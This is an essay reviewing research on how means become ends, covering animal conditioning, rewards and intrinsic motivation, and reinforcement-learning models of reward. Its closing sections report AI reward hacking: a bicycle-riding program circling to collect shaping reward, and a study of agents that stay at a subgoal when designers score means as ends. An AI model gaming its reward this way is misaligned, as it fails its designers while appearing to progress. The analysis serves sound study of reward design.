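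A stored value could not have produced that response, because neither cue was worth anything when the two occurred together. To respond to the first cue later, a rat had to connect it to the second and the second to food, and such a plan changes when the food does. In Rescorla's order, one cue already had value to pass on when the two were paired. This suggests that whether a means becomes an end depends partly on whether the person met it when the original reward was already attractive. Someone who learned about banks long before caring about money might value a bank account only as a means to money.

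| Cue | What the experimenters measured | After they spoiled the food |
|---|---|---|
| Paired directly with food | How the animal responded when the cue appeared | The response disappeared |
| Paired directly with food | How hard the animal worked to make the cue appear | No clear change |
| Paired with a cue that already predicted food | How the animal responded when the cue appeared | The response persisted |
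| Paired with another cue before either predicted food | How the animal responded when the cue appeared | The response weakened |

The first two rows both concern a cue that came straight before food, but the animals had to do different things, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Getting ready to eat when a cue appears is useful only if the rat wants the food, so this response should depend on what the cue predicts. Pressing a lever to turn on the cue can depend instead on the cue's own stored value. The experiment in the first section supports this explanation because it measured two responses in the same study. After the sugar lost its value, rats visited the food cup less but did not visit the cue less.

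This is still an explanation after the fact. Rescorla's procedures differed from those of Parkinson's team, and the amount of training may have mattered. Rigoli points out that nobody has tested whether long training makes a conditioned reinforcer more resistant to devaluation, as it does lever pressing. The brain evidence also complicates the explanation. After Burke and colleagues damaged the basolateral amygdala in twelve rats, the rats no longer worked for the cue. But the team also cites earlier studies in which similar damage left animals unable to adjust their responses to a cue after its food lost value. If one region is needed both for using the cue's own value and for updating what it predicts, the two kinds of learning are probably less separate than they appear in the table.

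The third row is weaker evidence for acquired ends than it appears. Rigoli takes it to mean that the tone was an incentive and no longer a means to food. But on the usual interpretation, as Ghirlanda and colleagues summarise it, direct pairing with food mainly links the cue to the food, whereas second-order conditioning mainly links the tone to a response. The tone may then trigger a reaction, as a cue triggers a habit, without the animal wanting it. An experiment to settle this would spoil the food and test whether animals will work to hear the tone, and Rigoli reports that no one has done this.

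### The salt lever

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment in 2013 that is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a cue carries only a stored number. A lever slid into the box, and then a tube delivered a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea straight into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and soon backed away from the lever whenever it appeared. A different lever signalled a dose of sugar.

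Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, which they had never been before. The next time the salt lever appeared, with no salt following, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They had not tasted the salt while short of sodium, so they had had no chance to learn that it was now good.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this should not happen. The rule does not change a cue's stored value without a new pairing. If the lever's value was −8 after training, it should have stayed at −8, and the rats should have kept away until they had tasted salt and enjoyed it. Instead, the lever's attraction changed with the rats' need. Robinson and Berridge argued that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction from what the animal has learned about it and the animal's current bodily state.

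This result may be compatible with Parkinson's, in which the food's value changed but the cue's did not. Robinson and Berridge measured whether the rats approached the lever, not whether they would learn something new to make it appear. They also changed a bodily need, the need for salt, and animals may have evolved a special response to it because a shortage can kill them. Parkinson's rats had to learn that the sugar had become sickening. A cue's value might change at once when a bodily need changes, but stay the same when the animal learns that the food is sickening.

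The salt rats also differ from Balleine's full rats, which had to eat the food in their new state before they adjusted. Dickinson and Balleine have proposed that the body's needs can directly affect how strongly a cue attracts an animal, but that the animal has to learn an outcome's value from experience before that value can guide its deliberate actions. This proposal fits both results. It also means that a person might suddenly feel drawn to something because of a need but not plan to get it until they had tried it.

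If the experimenters had tested only rats with plenty of salt in their bodies, the rats' dislike of the salt lever would have seemed learned and fixed. Likewise, a learned attraction that seems independent of food may depend on some bodily state that the experimenter didn't change.

### How long a cue lasts without its reward

The tests described so far lasted days, not years. Gerdjikov and colleagues gave 36 rats four daily sessions in which pressing a lever turned off the lights but never brought food, and the rats still clearly preferred that lever on the fourth day. A simple stored value with a high learning rate would have faded sooner. But the researchers had deliberately made extinction slow. After the first day of training, food followed only a third of the blackouts, so the rats were used to blackouts without food. Each rat also received amphetamine before three of the four sessions.

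A cue can lose its reinforcing power slowly, which may be why the reviews in the first section differ on how long conditioned reinforcers last. But for a goal to outlive its reward in a strong sense, the animal would have to keep pursuing it through hundreds of unrewarded attempts, and none of these experiments shows anything close to that.

The best reason to think that something permanent survives is *renewal*, in which a faded response can return when the animal meets the cue in a different box. A response can also return after a quiet interval, even in the same box, which some researchers explain by treating the passage of time as a change of setting. A rat that stops responding to a light apparently still remembers that the light meant food, but has also learned that it means nothing in a particular place or for the time being.

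This helps to explain why a fear that seemed cured can return in a new town. It less clearly supports the case for independent goals, because a rat that plans could show renewal too. It could reasonably expect a light that failed to bring food in one box to bring it in another, so it may respond again only because it expects food. An informative experiment would spoil the food first, then extinguish the rat's pressing for the light in one box, and finally offer it the lever in another. If the rat started pressing again for a light that led only to food it disliked, its attachment to the light would have survived both the loss of the food's value and extinction.

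## Human experiments on adopted goals and withdrawn rewards

A rat will work for a light only after it has seen the light come before food several times. People can adopt a goal without such pairings. If a researcher tells a volunteer that a particular squiggle counts as success, the volunteer will start looking for ways to produce it on the next trial.

### Treating a meaningless picture as a reward

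McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether people learn from new outcomes that match a goal as they do from familiar rewards. The picture that served as the goal kept changing, so no picture had time to build up a stored value. The pictures still worked as a substitute for rewards, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. People who did well on a separate test of executive function, the group of abilities that includes holding an instruction in mind, learned better from the pictures.

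In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) examined the drawbacks of this flexibility. In each block of their task, students saw six images twelve times each and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each image. In some blocks, a correct answer displayed "+1". In others, the screen first showed two abstract pictures, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal, and a correct answer displayed the goal picture. Students then pressed another key to "collect" a good outcome, which let the researchers check that they had recognised it.

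The first experiment varied the number of goal pictures in a block from one to four. The 54 students in the analysis learned better from points than from pictures, even when a block had only one goal picture. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations, or between 3 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the number of goal pictures rose. This further drop is odd because the screen showed the goal on every trial, so students never had to remember more than one at a time. They also recognised goal pictures about as well as they recognised points. Molinaro and Collins infer that people try to work out one overall rule for what counts as good, which uses up working memory they need for learning the keys.

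If so, a simple rule should help. In the second experiment, the 51 students in the analysis saw eight figures per block that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature determined which figures were goals; for example, every filled figure was a goal. In others, students had to consider all three features. Each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but students learned more accurately with the simple rule, by 0.54 standard deviations (3 to 13 points), although nobody had told them to look for a rule.

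The simple rule also made goals much easier to recognise, but this does not seem to explain the result. Students whose recognition improved most did not reliably learn better, and the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for recognition errors. The researchers excluded 20 of the 71 people who finished this experiment, mostly for inattention, so the results may not hold for less attentive people.

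A reanalysis of an earlier experiment comes closest to showing an acquired end. Students who had been indifferent between goal and nongoal pictures came to prefer the goal pictures when the same pictures stayed goals throughout. To test whether they now liked these pictures for themselves, a researcher would have to announce that the pictures no longer counted and see whether anyone still pressed a key to bring them up. Another experiment in the series came fairly close to this test by making the same picture a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others. Students learned less well, perhaps because a picture kept some of its appeal after its label changed, though they may simply have found the changes confusing.

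### Why an instructed goal may still be a means

The students took part for course credit and probably wanted to do well, and some may have hoped to please the researchers. The goal picture showed that they had got the answer right, so they could have valued it only as a sign of competence. Rigoli raised the same doubt about volunteers who follow instructions to read words. He says nobody has yet shown that an instruction can make people value a neutral outcome for its own sake. Even if it can, he thinks it might do so by linking the outcome with approval or by revealing that somebody else wants it.

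An earlier review, *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), uses a scene from Roald Dahl's *Matilda* to show how a goal can change the way an activity feels. Bruce Bogtrotter steals a slice of chocolate cake and enjoys it. His headmistress then forces him to eat a whole cake in front of the school. He soon feels sick, but when the other children cheer him on, he finishes it with new energy. The scene fits Rigoli's doubt just as well, because the cheering revives Bruce.

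People sometimes stick to a goal after it has stopped serving its purpose. In studies described in the same review, volunteers had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as they could. Once they had planned a route, a disruption moved some of them closer to the other target. Switching would then have been faster, but they typically carried on towards the first one. For a few seconds, they seem to have pursued the first target for its own sake. But they may have missed the shortcut or wanted to avoid the effort of planning again.

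### When the pay stops

If rewarded activities simply became ends, paying people to do something should make them like it more. Edward Deci tested this in three experiments, published in 1971 as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the experiments in detail. In the first, Deci had 24 students come in on three different days to work on puzzles, fitting solid shapes together to match a drawing. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The students could read magazines or do as they liked, while someone secretly timed how long they went on with the puzzles. In the second session, Deci paid half of the students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he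 told those students the money had run out.

The paid students spent much less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first. The unpaid students' time also fell, but by less. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict the larger drop among the paid students. Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 3 to a student for the fun of it, and the dollar adds 5. While the pay lasts, the value of solving puzzles rises from 3 towards 8. When the pay stops, the value falls back towards 3, but under the rule it does not fall below 3.

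Deci thought the missing factor was how people explain their own behaviour. A student who works on a puzzle for a dollar starts to see the dollar as the reason, and loses the sense of doing it by choice. Praise should not have this effect if it tells people they are good at something without pressing them to continue. In another experiment, Deci praised students instead of paying them, and they stayed interested while an unpraised group lost interest.

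Deci also paid one of two four-person teams of headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the pay stopped, the paid team hardly got any faster, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is doubtful, since someone who loves writing headlines might spend longer on them.

None of this is strong evidence. The result of the puzzle experiment was only marginally significant, and *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (Calder, 1975) already discussed problems with Deci's methods. Ryan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Deci, concede that a leading journal would be very unlikely to publish his paper today.

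Later experiments support him better. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some young children a "good player" award for drawing. Days later, when the children could choose what to do, those who had earned the award spent less time drawing than children who had not heard of one. A surprise award did not have this effect, so working for the prize, rather than receiving it, seems to have reduced their drawing.

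Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello ran a similar experiment on helping. Toddlers of about 20 months tried to help nearly 90 per cent of the time when an adult dropped something or couldn't reach it. The adult then gave some of them a cube that worked a jingling toy, thanked others, and did not respond to the rest. When the children later had another chance to help, those who had received cubes helped less than either other group. A parent who wants a child to value helping for its own sake might therefore do better to thank the child, or even not respond, than to give a reward.

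### Which rewards lower interest

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. The table gives the difference in interest between rewarded and unrewarded groups, in standard deviations. Negative values mean the rewarded group showed less interest.

| What people received | Activity in free time afterwards | Interest they reported |
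|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| A reward they did not expect | no clear effect (+0.01) | no clear effect (+0.05) |
| A reward that did not depend on doing the activity | no clear effect (−0.14) | no clear effect (+0.21) |
| A promised reward for working on the activity | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A promised reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A promised reward for doing it well | −0.28 | no clear effect (−0.01) |

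Rewards did the most harm when people who did very well got the full amount and everyone else got less, as many employers arrange it. In studies where participants received less than the maximum, free-time activity was 0.88 standard deviations lower than in unrewarded groups, excluding one unusual study. People who get a smaller reward also learn that they did not do very well, which may be what discourages them. Rewards for simply working on an activity did more harm to children than to college students, while praise clearly increased the students' free-time activity but not the children's.

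Payment can reduce people's interest in an activity, but it can increase their interest when money is naturally part of the activity. In a 1975 study by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, payment greatly increased people's interest in a coin-flipping game, where winning money is part of the fun, but reduced their interest in an activity that didn't naturally involve money.

The two columns of the table do not agree very well. People who had earned a reward for doing well spent less of their free time on the activity, yet said they found it just as interesting. Perhaps they did not know their own motives. Or perhaps they still liked the activity but had come to think of it as work, so they rested in their free time. In that case, the free-time measure would exaggerate how much interest they had lost.

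Behaviourists disputed the effect. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis that found it minimal and largely unimportant for schools, according to *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001). Two years later, Robert Eisenberger and Cameron called the effect a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied that these analyses had left out many studies, miscoded others, and included tasks that experimenters had chosen because they were dull, so people had little interest to lose.

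The two sides disagreed less than the word "myth" suggests. Cameron and her colleagues found almost no effect on free-time behaviour (−0.06, against −0.24 in the larger 1999 analysis) when they pooled every kind of reward, but that average mixes praise, which raises interest, with prizes, which lower it. For tangible rewards alone, Cameron and Pierce also found a drop, of 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the 1999 analysis. The two sides disagreed more sharply about rewards for finishing a task, where only Deci's side found a significant effect. Ryan and colleagues say that nobody has seriously challenged the 1999 results since. They are hardly neutral, because Richard Ryan helped to write the 1999 analysis, but Cameron and Pierce's result also supports its main conclusion about tangible rewards.

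These results count against any simple rule that rewarded activities become ends. But the participants already enjoyed what they were doing, so the reward seems to have turned something like an end into a means. Allport's sailor supposedly changed in the opposite direction, from working for pay to loving the sea. An experiment on people who start out bored by the activity would test this story better, but the main 1999 analysis deliberately excluded such people.

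In Deci and Ryan's broader theory, however, people can make an uninteresting activity their own when it leaves them feeling free, capable and close to other people. The theory treats these as basic psychological needs. A behaviourist would count these feelings as new rewards and say the activity still depends on reward.

Brain scans suggest that feeling capable is rewarding. In a 2010 study, Kou Murayama and colleagues gave volunteers a simple stopwatch game. Regions that respond to reward were more active when people succeeded than when they failed, whether or not money depended on it. After the pay stopped, these regions responded less in people who had played for money than in those who had been paid unexpectedly, and the first group also played less in their free time. Because unpaid success can also activate these regions, the reward-like signals in McDougle's experiment with pictures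 may have reflected the pleasure of being right.

### Learning what to want from other people

Children see others being kind or cruel, and see what follows, long before their own rewards and punishments could teach them the same lessons. In a 1963 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched a film of someone attacking a doll were more likely to do the same if the attacker was rewarded, and less likely if the attacker was punished. Rigoli argues that the children may have learned only that hitting the doll was a possible means to a reward, which they already wanted.

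In 1976, Sidney Arenson tested whether watching others earn a reward can also make a cue attractive. Some children earned a reward that always came after a visual cue, and others only watched. Later, both groups were more likely than a third group to do something that produced the cue, even though no reward followed. Like the rats that worked for a light, the children who had watched may have wanted either the cue itself or the reward that used to follow it. Nobody has tested which by making the reward worthless in this kind of experiment.

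People also imitate others when they see no reward. Some of this imitation is automatic, as when two friends in conversation fall into the same posture. A child may also copy another child's game to become friends. Rigoli thinks neither explanation covers children who, when alone, pursue the goal they think another person had, and who may use different movements to reach it. He suggests that people are disposed to adopt the goals they see others pursue, and calls this *imitative incentive learning*.

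The evidence that people adopt new goals from others is thin. Molinaro and Collins's review cites "goal contagion", in which seeing someone pursue a goal prompts an observer to pursue it too, as a sign that people get many of their goals this way. But in a 2004 experiment by Henk Aarts and colleagues, reading about someone trying to earn money led readers to pursue money more only if they already cared about it. Rigoli reasonably takes this to mean that the story activated an existing goal rather than creating a new one. A recent meta-analysis also found the evidence for goal contagion inconclusive.

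In another experiment, people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, then made the same kind of choice for a partner who told them what he preferred. Afterwards, their own choices moved closer to his. They may have adopted his preferences, but he had also told them whether they had chosen well, so his approval may have trained them.

The best example is a 2008 study of three- to five-year-olds by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their work, so they evidently did not care about discs. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. Afterwards, receiving discs for correct answers improved their work.

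Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, because the children had never received anything else with it. That conclusion seems premature, because a child who sees other children collecting discs may guess that they are good for something, or may want one to avoid being left out. The researchers could have tested the first possibility by showing the children that the discs could not be exchanged for anything. The second is harder to rule out, because the approval and company of other children are also rewards.

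### From several customs to one value

Psychologists have studied conditioned reinforcement almost entirely with concrete cues such as lights and tones, rather than abstract values such as honesty, generosity and respect for tradition. Rigoli suggests how people might get from concrete cues to abstract values. For example, a young woman's family may approve when she attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and obeys her parents, and she may come to value each of these. Her brain may then identify "respecting tradition" as what they have in common. From then on she would pursue that, even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her. Rigoli says that this is speculation and that nobody has tested it.

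The idea resembles Sotala's account of values as concepts that group together rewarded situations. It also gets a little indirect support from the students in Molinaro and Collins's experiment, who found, without being asked to, the feature that all the goal figures shared. But those students were looking for a way to recognise success in a task, and the experiment did not test whether they would value a new figure with the same feature. Molinaro and Collins propose studying how people extend such rules to new outcomes, and whether the rules lead to systematic mistakes.

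As with the girl whose parents punished her for lying, several rules fit the same examples. Attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying one's parents all respect tradition, but they also all please one's parents. If the young woman's brain settled on pleasing her parents, she would be back to pursuing the reward she started with. The two rules predict different behavior when her parents give up a custom themselves. She should drop it too if she wants to please them, but may keep it and argue with them if she values tradition.

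A laboratory version would reward children for following several made-up customs with a common theme, make the reward worthless, and then offer them a new custom that fits the theme. If the children adopted it more readily than a new custom that did not fit, they would have acquired a general goal that did not depend on the value of the original reward.

### How long adopted values last

Even a good result in that experiment would cover only a short part of a child's life. The longest of Deci's three experiments followed the headline writers for about ten weeks after their last payment, and Molinaro and Collins's first two experiments each consisted of 432 trials. Researchers can see people adopt a goal within seconds and can follow them for days or weeks after a reward stops, but they could not withhold every reward for honesty from a volunteer for thirty years.

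Surveys cover longer periods than experiments. Rigoli cites a large body of research suggesting that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults, though a radical change in their lives may alter them. He takes this as a hint that acquired ends form early and then resist extinction. But most adults still live among people who share their values and reward them with approval, so surveys can't show whether those values would last without reward.

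Studies of people who move away from the community that taught them a value would be more informative, especially if researchers recorded who still praised them for it. A man who keeps his village's customs in a city where nobody recognises them has lost his neighbours' approval, but he may still keep them partly for his mother's approval when he tells her about it on the phone.

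## Formal models of how a means acquires reward of its own

Suppose a researcher followed the man from the village for years and found that he kept its customs after his mother had died and nobody else praised him. This would be good evidence that he valued the customs, but it would not explain how they became rewarding in themselves. Researchers try to explain this with formal models. They write down a reward function and a learning rule, then work out how an agent with both would behave.

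Reward in such a model has no obvious counterpart in a person, a problem the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward*. In the standard theory, the agent uses a single number to update its stored values and also tries to maximize that number. A signal used for updating should be simple enough to be inborn, like the response to sugar or to a burn. But people's goals can be as complicated as proving a theorem or raising happy children.

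One answer is that reward consists only of the inborn signals. On this view, science and love are only ways to get more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly, which AI researchers call *wireheading*. Yet people consider similar behavior, such as compulsively scrolling on a phone, a problem, and can resist it when they think about it. The other answer is that reward consists of achieving the goals a person has acquired. This fits what people care about, but it leads to a regress, because learning a new goal must itself aim at something, and on this view it could only aim at goals the person had already acquired.

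### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, develop the first answer by starting from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a *set point*, the level at which the body works best. They define drive as the distance from the set point, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

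reward = drive before − drive after

If a rat is 5 units short of energy, a meal of 3 units leaves it 2 short, so the reward is 5 − 2 = 3. If the rat is already at its set point, the same meal takes it 3 units past, and the reward is 0 − 3 = −3. Keramati and Gutkin also let drive grow faster than distance, so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. If drive is the square of the distance, for example, the meal is worth 25 − 4 = 21 to a rat 5 units short, but only 9 − 0 = 9 to a rat 3 units short.

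They also prove that an animal that seeks this kind of reward will keep its body as stable as it can if it *discounts* the future, giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without discounting, the gains and losses along the way cancel out, and only the first and last states matter. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would score as well as one that had eaten regularly.

In this model, whatever an animal learns remains a means of keeping its body in balance. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an older experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop shrank over eight days as the animals learned to warm themselves in advance. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The warming response weakened after a few such days, as we would expect if it served only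 to keep their temperature steady.

Even the taste of food may be partly a means. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the signal that keeps food rewarding arises during digestion, below awareness, and that earlier signals, such as taste, stand in for it. But animals drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value, and keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Findings like these helped turn psychologists against the older theory that all reward is the reduction of a drive such as hunger.

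### Set points for wealth and reputation

*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) extends the model to goals that people set themselves. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form set points for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status, and find it rewarding to move closer to them. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge an evening of studying by whether it brings her closer to law school, without having to compare every life she might lead.

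Money is a difficult case for set-point models because people who get richer often still want more. Some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. That behavior fits a set point for a day's earnings, but a miser's does not. If his set point were 1,000 coins, the 1,001st coin would make him slightly worse off. A set point that rose with every coin would describe him better, but the model would then need a rule for how set points move.

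In one cited experiment, volunteers ran a virtual zoo and chose between offers of lions and elephants. They considered both the size of each offer and which animal they lacked, as people balancing two needs would. But the researchers paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a volunteer who wanted only money would have chosen the same way. The experiment shows that people can keep two totals in balance when they are paid to, but it doesn't show that the volunteers came to want a balanced zoo for its own sake.

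The regress that de Font-Reaulx describes applies here too, because something has to explain why the student adopted that set point. For bodily needs, Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that homeostatic theories leave the set points for evolution to explain. They also argue that a need is often a limit to respect rather than a quantity to maximise. An animal might want to gather food while keeping its average risk of death below some level, and the best way to do that may be to choose at random, with even odds, whether to forage. Maximising a single reward number never requires that kind of random choice. Some values may be limits too, as when the girl who learned not to lie doesn't want to tell as many truths as possible.

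### Why evolution might reward a means

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution should give an animal. They simulated agents on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness, which stood for reproductive success, for every step when it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agents learned by trial and error over 75,000 steps, and the team tried 3,240 reward functions to find which produced the fittest agents.

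The best reward function penalised thirst. A hungry agent lost 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty, but only 0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, although water was only a means to eating. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents drank too often and did not eat enough.

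In a second simulation, the food was in boxes that the agents had to open, and in one version no food appeared for the first half of their lives. The best reward function made it less unpleasant for a hungry agent to be next to a box it had just opened. The agents therefore learned to open boxes long before there was anything in them, which an observer would probably have called play, and they could start eating as soon as food appeared.

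These extra rewards help agents that learn slowly and cannot see far ahead. A perfect planner would not need them, because it could work out that drinking makes eating possible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis likewise argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an artificial agent has limited abilities, its designer may do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

This is a clear case of a means becoming an end, but it happens to a species and not to an individual, since each agent's dislike of thirst was inborn rather than learned. In these simulations, the inborn reward captured what was true in every environment, that water helps, while each agent had to learn where its own water was. Evolution could therefore give people a taste for company or for exploring, but not for the banknotes of a particular country. Hamidi and Deacon make the speculative suggestion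 that patterns of brain activity might copy themselves and compete within one lifetime, and so shape a person's reward function in a similar way.

### Stored value inside the reward function

Rigoli proposes a way for this to happen within a single life. Pairing a light with food gives the light a stored value, and when the rat later decides what to do, it treats that value as the light's own reward. In the first section's example, the light's value had reached 8.75 when the experimenter spoiled the food. A planner that counts only food as reward now gives the light 0. On Rigoli's account, the rat presses because its plan ends in a light still worth 8.75.

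An obvious objection is that this confuses a forecast of reward with what an outcome is worth in itself. Rigoli replies, as in the first section, that anyone who thinks people can learn a reward function cannot rule out the idea by definition. He adds that a stored value is a natural candidate for a learned reward, because it attaches directly to the light and not to the light's connection with food.

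The rats' continued pressing after the devaluation does not necessarily confirm this. A rat might plan only as far as the light and let the light's stored value stand for everything that usually follows, much as a chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position without playing out the rest of the game. The rat would still press after the food was spoiled because the stored value would be out of date, but the light would still be a means to the food.

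The two explanations make different predictions when the food is still good and the rat plans all the way to it. If the light is an end, its 8.75 adds to the food's 10 for a total of 18.75, but if the 8.75 is a forecast of the food, the total is 10. An experimenter could offer one lever that produced the light and then food, and another that produced slightly more food at the same delay but no light. A rat that valued the light for itself should give up a little food to see it, though the experimenter would have to check that the rat was not choosing the light just because it liked being warned that food was coming.

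Some evidence suggests that the brain treats the two roles of a cue differently. Rigoli describes a 2008 experiment in which damage to rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, affected working for a cue as a way to get food, but not working for the cue itself. The cue could have strengthened the response directly, so the experiment does not show that rats working for the cue itself were planning with the cue as a new end.

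Rigoli thinks the mechanism may have evolved because planning takes so much effort. Money leads to good things in most situations, so a person who simply pursues money avoids a lot of calculation. However, an ordinary subgoal would save much of the same effort. Rigoli's example of a subgoal is going into business to get rich, and a person with that subgoal would presumably give up the business if it stopped making money. His argument explains why it helps to plan only as far as getting money, but not why anyone would keep wanting money after learning that it is useless.

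### The arithmetic of hoarding

How much does a miser have to like his coins before he stops spending them? Suppose that a coin buys something worth 1, once, and that holding it gives him a small reward b at every step. He discounts by 0.99, so each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. If he never spends the coin, he gets

b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100b

Spending the coin at once gives him 1, so he does better by hoarding it whenever b exceeds 0.01. Even if he likes one step of owning the coin only a fiftieth as much as what it would buy, he never spends it. Waiting a while and then spending is no better, because he faces the same choice at every step.

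The more he cares about the future, the smaller the attachment b that can turn him into a miser. With a discount factor of 0.9, b would have to exceed 0.1, but with a factor of 0.999, anything above 0.001 would be enough.

Combined with Rigoli's mechanism, this predicts far more misers than there are. A coin that reliably buys something worth 1 should have a stored value of about 1. If that value counted as a reward at every step, holding the coin would be worth 100, and hardly anyone would spend it. Perhaps the reward comes only when a person gets the coin, or only part of the stored value enters the reward function.

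Extinction would also limit hoarding. Suppose that b starts at 1 and falls by a tenth of its current value with each step on which the coin brings nothing else. Delaying a purchase worth 1 by one step loses 0.01 in value, so he does better to keep the coin until b drops below 0.01. This takes 44 steps, and then he spends it. A stored value that fades therefore makes him slow to spend, but he would become a miser only if the reward lasted.

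### A value that guides without becoming an end

Designers of learning programs often want to reward progress, because a program rewarded only when it succeeds may take a very long time to learn. But the program may then pursue the rewards for progress and never reach the goal. In a 1998 study by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving.

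Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential, and rewards only changes in it:

extra reward = 0.99 × potential after − potential before

The bicycle program now loses as much reward by moving away from the destination as it gained by approaching, so it gains nothing by circling. Suppose that a coin has potential p while it is held and 0 once it is spent. Each step of holding the coin gives 0.99p − p = −0.01p, for a discounted total of −p if the coin is held forever. Spending it gives 1 − p. Spending is therefore better by exactly 1, however large p is, just as it would be with no extra reward.

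The table compares a miser whose b is 0.02 with a shaped agent whose p is 2. It also shows what happens in a devaluation test, when the coin can no longer buy anything.

| Extra reward | Spend a good coin | Spend a worthless coin | Hold either coin for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 for every step of holding | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Change in a potential of 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The shaped agent's totals are negative because it received its extra reward earlier, when it earned the coin, and that reward is later taken back whether it spends the coin or keeps it. From any starting point, the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they never change which course of action is best and only make it easier to find. Once the coin is worthless, the shaped agent has no reason to prefer keeping it, while the miser still does.

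This gives a fairly exact way to separate a value that guides an agent from one that has become an end. Both can make the agent work hard to get the coin. With a guiding value, the agent gets credit for reaching the coin and then loses it, whereas with an end, the agent keeps getting reward for as long as it has the coin. Experiments that count how often a rat presses for a brief light mostly measure how keen it is to get the light. A more informative experiment would let the rat keep the light on, but only by delaying a meal.

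### When a small confusion is enough

The miser's reward function treats part of a coin's usefulness as good in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much harm this kind of mistake can do when a designer makes it in an AI system's reward function. Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of taking it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there, it can stay or move on to a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

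Suppose that each attempt to leave the starting state succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the goal is worth 100. An agent that always heads for the goal earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because passing through it is a good sign, then under the designer's scoring the agent earns 5 per step by staying there and about 1.03 by going on to the goal and starting again. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any score above about 0.99 for the intermediate state would have had the same effect.

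Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example. Their reward function mixes the true reward with the value of each state, which is the reward a perfect agent could expect from there on. An agent that maximises this mixture does as badly as possible, however small the share of value, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. With a 10 per cent share of value, their proof works when the goal is worth more than 900 and attempts to leave succeed less than about 3 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent share, the proof requires a goal worth more than 90,000. These bounds may be stricter than necessary, but they show that a slight confusion is not disastrous everywhere.

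Mixing value into the reward function is dangerous when the agent can't return to the goal often and can stay at the means as long as it likes. If attempts to leave the ordinary state almost always succeeded, the designer would have to score the intermediate state above about 50, rather than 0.99, to keep the agent there. The miser meets both conditions because he can spend each coin only once but can hold it indefinitely. The calculation is the same whether a designer mixed in the value or the agent's own learning did, as in Rigoli's mechanism.

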